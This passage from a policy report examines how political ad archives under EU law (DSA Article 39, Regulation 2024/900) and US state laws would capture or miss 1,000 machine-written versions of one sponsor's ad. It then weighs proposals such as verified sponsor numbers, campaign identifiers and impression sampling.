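Repeats give a rough idea of how many versions are missing. If nearly every version in the collection appeared only once, there must be many more. A common formula estimates the number of unseen versions as the square of the number seen once, divided by twice the number seen twice. With 10,000 volunteers, about 48 versions would appear once and one would appear twice, which gives 48² / 2 = 1,152 unseen versions, close to the true 951. The collection shows that the family is large but doesn't measure its size well, because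 two repeats instead of one would cut the estimate by about half, and with no repeats the formula gives no answer.

The most important assumption is that volunteers resemble the people the sponsor is targeting. People who install a research tool are probably more interested in politics than most, and night-shift nurses may be rare among them. If people in the target audience are only a fifth as likely to volunteer as other adults, the number of versions caught falls from 49 to about 10. The number falls by the same amount if the tool is a browser extension that misses ads on phones and four fifths of the impressions are on phones.

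Recruiting volunteers in the areas an ad targets raises the chance of capturing it. The Australian project sought participants in key electorates. If 100 volunteers lived in one electorate of 120,000 voters, an ad that reached 1,000 people there would have a 57 percent chance of reaching at least one of them.

The calculation also assumes that the versions go to separate audiences. If the sponsor shows all 1,000 versions to the same 1,000 people, there is a 95 percent chance that the audience includes no volunteers and none of the versions are recorded. In the other 5 percent of cases, a single volunteer could record all 1,000. The average number of versions recorded is still 49.

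Finally, someone has to notice that the 49 ads belong together. If a language model reworded every version, researchers face the same grouping problem as in an archive, but with far fewer ads to compare.

The same arithmetic would apply to letters and texts if volunteers agreed to share them. If Kloiber had sent 30,000 letters, one or two would have gone to volunteers on average. The opening text in Wisconsin would have reached about 55 volunteers. But with 10,000 replies, the chance of recording at least one conversation with the bot would have been about 40 percent.

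## What the law requires archives to hold, and proposals to change it

European Union law requires ad archives to hold more than any other law does. The largest platforms must keep a public record of every ad they show in the EU, and a newer regulation also requires details about who is behind a political ad, what it cost and whom it targeted. But Google and Meta stopped accepting political ads in the EU just before the newer rules took effect, and the EU's own archive of political ads is still a pilot. American states have passed narrower laws, and a court barred Maryland from applying its law to newspapers. None of these laws requires an archive to mark which ads are versions of the same message.

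### Every ad on the largest platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, has its strictest rules for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 39 requires each of them to run an all-ads repository that people can search by several criteria at once and that software can query. For each ad, the repository must include:

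- the content and subject of the ad
- the person or organization behind it, and whoever paid if that was someone else
- the dates it ran
- whether the advertiser aimed it at particular groups, and the main criteria for including or excluding people
- the number of people it reached, by country where it targeted particular groups

The record must stay public until a year after the ad last ran, and it may not contain personal data about viewers. Platforms do not have to publish what the ad cost.

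An ad about a fuel tax enters this kind of repository whether or not anyone recognizes it as political, which is why the European audits described earlier could find so many undeclared ads. But when a platform removes an ad for breaking the law or the platform's own terms, Article 39 requires it to delete the ad's content and the names of the sponsor and payer from the repository, and to add the reasons for the removal. The dates, targeting criteria and number of people reached stay in the record. This rule may be why researchers in Hungary lost access to ads that Google had taken down.

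In December 2025 the European Commission, which enforces these rules, fined X €120 million, partly over its ad repository. This was the Commission's first penalty under the DSA. It found that the records left out the content and topic of ads and the legal entity that paid for them, and that long delays and other barriers made the repository hard to use. The Commission had reached similar preliminary findings about TikTok in May 2025, but TikTok avoided a fine by making binding commitments. It agreed to show each ad in full as it appears in users' feeds, including any links, and to update the repository within 24 hours. It also agreed to publish the advertiser's targeting choices and viewer totals by gender, age group and country. Under these commitments, TikTok's archive would come closer than most to storing the version delivered to users, though it's unclear which version it would store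 if an ad looked different to each viewer.

The Commission is still working out what a good repository should contain. The Brussels Times' *EU seeks input on ad data rules to fight scams and disinformation* (2026) reported that the Commission asked researchers, journalists and companies in November for evidence to use in technical guidelines. A week earlier, the European Commission's *Study on "Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks"* (2026) had concluded that the DSA has not yet shown how well the platforms' safeguards against harmful advertising work.

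### Extra rules for political ads

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) has applied in full since October 10, 2025. It covers political ads in any medium, including those by or for politicians and parties and those "liable and designed to influence" an election, a referendum, voting behavior or a legislative process. It therefore covers an ad that urges people to oppose a fuel tax being considered by parliament, even if the ad names no politician.

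Each ad must carry a label that identifies it as political, names the sponsor and whoever ultimately controls the sponsor, and links to a longer transparency notice. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1410* (2025) sets out the format. A video can show the full label throughout, or it can show the label on the whole screen for at least three seconds at the beginning or end and keep the sponsor's name, the political marking and the link visible for the rest of the video. The label must stay in place when someone shares the ad.

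The notice holds much more than an Article 39 record.

| | All-ads repository under the DSA | Transparency notice for a political ad |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Name | Name, contact details, and whoever ultimately controls the sponsor |
| Money | Who paid | Who paid, the amount for the ad and where relevant the campaign, and whether the money was public or private and came from inside the EU |
| Targeting | Main criteria | Groups targeted, criteria, kinds of personal data, and the reasons for choosing them |
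| Audience | Number of people reached | Number of people who received a targeted ad, and views and engagement where feasible |
| AI | Nothing | Whether an AI system helped to target or deliver the ad |
| Kept for | One year after the ad last ran | Seven years after the ad last ran |

Most of this information comes from the sponsor, who is responsible for its accuracy. Publishers must make sure the information is complete and ask for a correction when a declaration is "manifestly erroneous", but they have no duty to investigate. A plausible false name could therefore get through, as it did on Facebook in 2018, although the sponsor now risks a fine of up to 6 percent of its annual income or budget.

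The entry on AI concerns only targeting and delivery. If Fair Roads had a European sister group that showed 1,000 machine-written texts to everyone in a country without using personal data, its notices would not mention AI, but if a person wrote one text and a platform's software chose who saw it, the notice would have to explain the role of AI. The EU's AI Act, a separate law, requires disclosure of some AI-written text on matters of public interest, but not when a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A campaign that reads its ads before running them could probably rely on that exception.

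The limits on targeting may affect AI-written versions of ads more than the disclosure rules do. An online political ad may use personal data only if the organization that decides how to use the data collected it directly from the person, with their explicit consent specifically for political advertising. Campaigns therefore cannot target people using data bought from a broker. They also may not build profiles from sensitive information such as political opinions, religion or health, or target people known to be more than a year below voting age.

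Parties may still email newsletters to members and subscribers without meeting these conditions, unless they use personal data to select who gets which message. A party that had a language model write a different email for each subscriber would have to meet them. But letters like David Kloiber's in Kentucky seem to fall outside the European rules, because the targeting limits apply only to online ads and the rules on labels and notices apply to paid advertising services, which do not include printing and postage.

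### How Google and Meta left

Google announced in 2024 that it would stop accepting political ads in the EU, and Meta followed in 2025. Google's *Update to Political Content policy (September 2025)* (2025) bans every ad that meets the Regulation's definition, along with any ad that features a party, a national candidate or officeholder, or a national referendum question. The ban applies to ads that Google's election archive left out, such as ads about fuel prices that named no politician.

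Some political ads still run in the EU despite platforms' bans on them, and platforms may argue that the Regulation does not apply to ads they never agreed to sell. Liberties' *Feedback on the draft Commission Implementing Regulation* (2026) argues that a platform that shows a political ad and earns money from it is the ad's publisher, whatever its policy. On that view, a platform that discovers such an ad would have to get the missing details from the advertiser and send them to the EU repository. The Regulation's text supports this reading, since its exception for online services covers only those that receive nothing for a particular message. But a hidden sponsor has little reason to provide those details once its ad is no longer running.

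Accounts of what happened to Google's older EU ads seem to conflict. Liz Carolan, who writes an Irish newsletter on technology and politics, noticed on September 28, 2025 that all EU countries had disappeared from the political section of Google's Ads Transparency Center. 404 Media's *Google Just Removed Seven Years of Political Advertising History from 27 Countries* reported that this made the ads and data on their targeting and cost inaccessible. Google had announced in August that it would end its EU political report but keep past election ads in the Ads Transparency Center, "subject to retention policies".

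Both accounts can be true. Google closed the political section of the site, where Carolan was looking and where visitors could browse by country and see spending and targeting. It promised to keep only the ads themselves, in the general section among millions of commercial ones.

That promise has probably expired. Google's notice gives no retention period, but the DSA requires only one year after an ad last ran. If Google applies that minimum, the last EU election ads were removed by the end of September 2026, and ads from the 2019 European election long before that. The Regulation's seven-year rule does not cover these ads, because the last of them ran shortly before it took effect. The public has therefore probably lost access to the archive, though Google may still hold the data, and anyone who downloaded the bulk dataset in time still has a copy.

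### The European repository

The Regulation also requires the Commission to build a single public archive of online political ads. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/818* (2026), adopted one day before the legal deadline, sets out the archive's technical design. A pilot opened on October 12, 2026, but participation is voluntary for publishers. Their obligations begin only when the full version opens, and the Commission has not set a date for that, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect* (2026). In January, Liberties asked for a fixed preparation period and warned that platforms could otherwise use the need to adapt as an excuse to delay.

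Once the repository is fully open, the largest platforms will keep political ads in their own archives and link those archives to the repository. Other online publishers, such as local news sites, will have 72 hours after an ad first appears to submit it. They will need a Commission account and approval, and can then send data automatically. If a platform removes an ad, the notice must stay available for seven years. That would preserve much of the information that disappears from an Article 39 repository, provided someone collected it.

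Each record requires four kinds of metadata:

- information that identifies the ad or ads
- a permanent web address for the ad, where one exists
- the language of the metadata
- the contents of the transparency notice

The identifying information could be, for example, the ad's text, a video transcript, links to its images or a number that the publisher assigns, but none of these is required. The repository has to give access to the ad itself, but a publisher could apparently identify it by number alone. Researchers would then have to open every ad to compare the wording.

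The records have version numbers, but these track corrections. Each submission receives an identifier, and if the publisher changes the data, it sends a correction with the same identifier and a higher version number. Suppose the European Fair Roads group runs 1,000 wordings and its publisher enters the wrong cost for one of them. The corrected record becomes version 2 of that submission, while the other 999 wordings may have unrelated identifiers. If the publisher corrected every record once, there would be 2,000 submissions for 1,000 wordings.

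A record can cover more than one ad, and publishers may use one notice for a whole campaign if its contents would be the same for every ad. The 1,000 wordings could then share a record, which would link them without anyone comparing the texts. But a notice has to describe the groups an ad targets. If Fair Roads aims one wording at nurses and another at farmers, each needs its own notice, so the tailored versions are the least likely to share a record.

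When a party pays an influencer directly, the platform earns nothing from the post and has no duty to archive it as a political ad. Under the DSA, platforms' repositories must include influencers' posts only if the influencers mark them as commercial communications, a category meant for promoting businesses. Influencers may have duties of their own, though. Liberties welcomed draft guidance that treated paid influencers as publishers, who would have to label their posts and submit them to the EU repository within 72 hours. But it argued in January 2026 that only new legislation could settle how the law treats influencers. Its brief on Hungary describes influencers' ordinary posts as outside the repository rules.

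The Regulation probably covers influencers, since its wording includes anyone paid to publish a political ad through an online service and has no exemption for small publishers. But the archive would depend on influencers to report their own posts, because platforms would not have to submit any that influencers left out.

### American state laws

The Honest Ads Act would have required ad archives under federal law, but it was not enacted, and state rules differ. California requires platforms to keep a public, machine-readable record of ads from committees that spend at least $500 with them in a year. The record must include a copy of the ad, its approximate number of views, its cost and the committee's identification number. New York's election board keeps an archive of online ads bought by independent groups.

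Washington State's law is older and covers companies that sell political advertising of any kind. They must let anyone inspect their records, which for online ads include the audience targeted and the audience reached. Google and Facebook announced in 2018 that they would stop selling ads for the state's elections, but some still ran. In 2022 a judge ordered Meta to pay $24.6 million for 822 violations, after it failed to give people who asked for records what the law required. A state appeals court upheld the penalty in 2024, and Meta asked the state's supreme court to review it.

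Maryland passed its law in 2018 in response to the Russian ads. It applied to websites with at least 100,000 monthly visitors, so it covered newspapers as well as Facebook. These sites had to publish the buyer's identity and the amount paid within 48 hours, and keep further records for the state to inspect. *The Washington Post*, *The Baltimore Sun* and other newspapers sued. In December 2019 the federal appeals court for the region ruled in their favor.

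The court objected that the law singled out political speech and placed the burden on the websites that carried it instead of the people who paid for it. It also noted that the Russian campaign had relied mostly on free posts and on ads that did not name candidates, which the law did not cover. Google had already stopped taking political ads in the state. But the court ruled only for the newspapers and declined to decide whether such a law could apply to social media companies. The ruling therefore leaves open whether a law aimed at the largest platforms, like the Honest Ads Act with its threshold of 50 million monthly viewers, would survive a challenge.

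### Testing proposals on 1,000 versions

Suppose Fair Roads Ohio runs 1,000 machine-written versions of its message, at $40 per version, from 20 pages. Each proposed change to the archives would reveal something different about these ads.

Under the current disclosure rules, the yes-or-no AI field that Brennen and colleagues suggested would miss machine-written text. If it covered text too, all 1,000 Fair Roads ads would be marked "yes", but so would many others. In an archive of 100,000 ads, 60,000 of which used AI, a search for "yes" would return the 1,000 Fair Roads ads along with 59,000 unrelated ones. The field would let researchers measure how common AI writing is among sponsors who disclose it, but it would do almost nothing to help them connect the different versions of one sponsor's message.

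**Verified sponsor numbers.** California's committee number could become a standard field, and platforms would check it against the official register. The 20 pages would then show the same number, and one search would return all 1,000 ads, even if their wording or the spelling of the sponsor's name varied.

A sponsor could get around sponsor numbers fairly cheaply by registering 20 organizations. At an assumed $200 each, that would add $4,000 to a $40,000 campaign. Registering one for every version would cost $200,000, five times as much as the ads. Liberties (2025) proposes that archives disclose the full chain of funding, which would expose a common backer of the 20 organizations if each reported its funding honestly.

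**A common identifier for a family.** EU law already defines a political advertising campaign as a series of linked ads with common preparation, sponsorship or funding, which is close to a family of versions. The notice has to give the campaign's total cost, but not a number that links its ads. The Commission can add items to the notice without a new law if they are needed to understand an ad's wider context and aims, and a campaign number seems to qualify.

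Sponsors could assign the number themselves, or platforms could assign it from what they know about accounts and payments. Platforms could also number undeclared ads that they later catch. Researchers would no longer have to compare 499,500 pairs of texts to find the Fair Roads family. If the sponsor used 20 payment cards, researchers would see 20 groups of 50, which would still be much easier to match. The main danger is false links, because an agency may buy ads for dozens of unrelated clients with one card. The number would not link ads across platforms unless every company used the same sponsor register.

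The three proposals above rely on archive records, so they can't show which combination of parts a viewer saw. An archive could store every distinct text and image that a platform shows, or save a random sample of impressions. If 1,000 versions of an ad receive equal numbers of impressions, the chance that a sample of *n* impressions includes a given version is 1 − 0.999^*n*.

| Impressions sampled | Chance of catching a given version | Versions caught out of 1,000 |
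|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 95 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 632 |
| 3,000 | 95% | 950 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 993 |

A few thousand saved impressions would therefore include nearly every version, and if the archive also recorded each viewer's broad age group and gender, researchers could see whether women and men got different messages. Sampling works less well when a platform shows some versions far more than others. A version with 20 impressions out of a million would have only a 6 percent chance of appearing in a sample of 3,000. Storing one copy of every distinct version would preserve the rare ones, and researchers could then use a sample to estimate who saw the common ones.

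**Universal ad transparency.** Laura Edelson and other researchers have proposed that American platforms archive all ads, as the EU requires. At the rate Facebook caught undeclared ads in the audit of 2020 and 2021, a political archive would miss about 780 of the 1,000 versions. An all-ads archive would hold all 1,000, but they would be hard to find, since a search for "diesel" would also return ads from truck dealers and repair shops. A sponsor number or family identifier would solve much of the problem of grouping the versions, so combining one with an all-ads archive would work better than either would alone.

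A universal rule might also be easier to defend in American courts, because it would cover every ad regardless of subject, while the Maryland law applied only to political speech. Platforms could still challenge a universal rule for forcing companies to publish information.

### Objections

The most serious objection is that detailed records can expose voters. If Fair Roads aims an ad at women over 60 who work nights in one village, it may reach three people, and neighbors could guess who they are from the criteria. The text alone can also expose someone if a model wrote it around their illness or debts. Leaving out small ads, as Meta did in its first targeting dataset, protects these people but hides the versions that outsiders can't otherwise see.

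An archive could publish the text and sponsor of every ad, remove personal details, and broaden the description of the audience until at least 100 people fit it. Researchers could get the exact targeting criteria separately. The EU Regulation already gives vetted researchers, journalists, civil society groups, election observers and political actors a right to request the information in the notice. This is a much wider group than Meta's approved researchers, but publishers have up to a month to answer, which is a long time in an election campaign.

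Campaigns also object that archives show their strategy to opponents. A rival who sees the audience and wording of every version can learn which messages Fair Roads is testing, and EU law also lets political actors request more information. Broadcasters' public files already reveal some of a campaign's strategy. One compromise is to publish the ads immediately and the exact targeting after the vote, but opponents and reporters could then learn too late that a candidate had made contradictory promises to two groups.

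Secrecy matters more to a private citizen than to a campaign. An individual who buys one political ad in the EU has to publish a name and an email address, which could invite harassment. A spending threshold, like the $500 in the Honest Ads Act, would exempt small buyers. It would have to apply to each sponsor's total spending, or the Fair Roads versions, at $40 each, would also be exempt.

The burden falls mainly on small publishers. A local news site that had to fill in 1,000 notices by hand, at five minutes each, would spend about 83 hours on them. The EU repository lets publishers submit data automatically and hosts it for free, which removes most of that burden for those that can write or buy the software. Meta and Google already store each ad and its payment details for billing, so adding another field should cost them little.

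The best-supported objection is that strict rules drive platforms out of the political-ad market. Google stopped taking political ads in Washington State, Maryland and Canada after each passed or enforced disclosure rules, and both companies have now left the EU political-ad market. Campaigns that obey the platforms' bans lose a cheap way to reach voters, while the Hungarian cases show that others keep advertising without declaring it.

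A platform can avoid requirements that apply only to political ads by banning those ads, but it could avoid a rule for all ads only by giving up advertising, which is a strong argument against putting every requirement on political ads alone. The EU repositories required by Article 39 cover all ads, so they still include political ads that get past Google's and Meta's bans, but they don't show the amounts spent. Adding spending and a sponsor number to Article 39 would restore part of what researchers lost when the two companies stopped accepting political ads.
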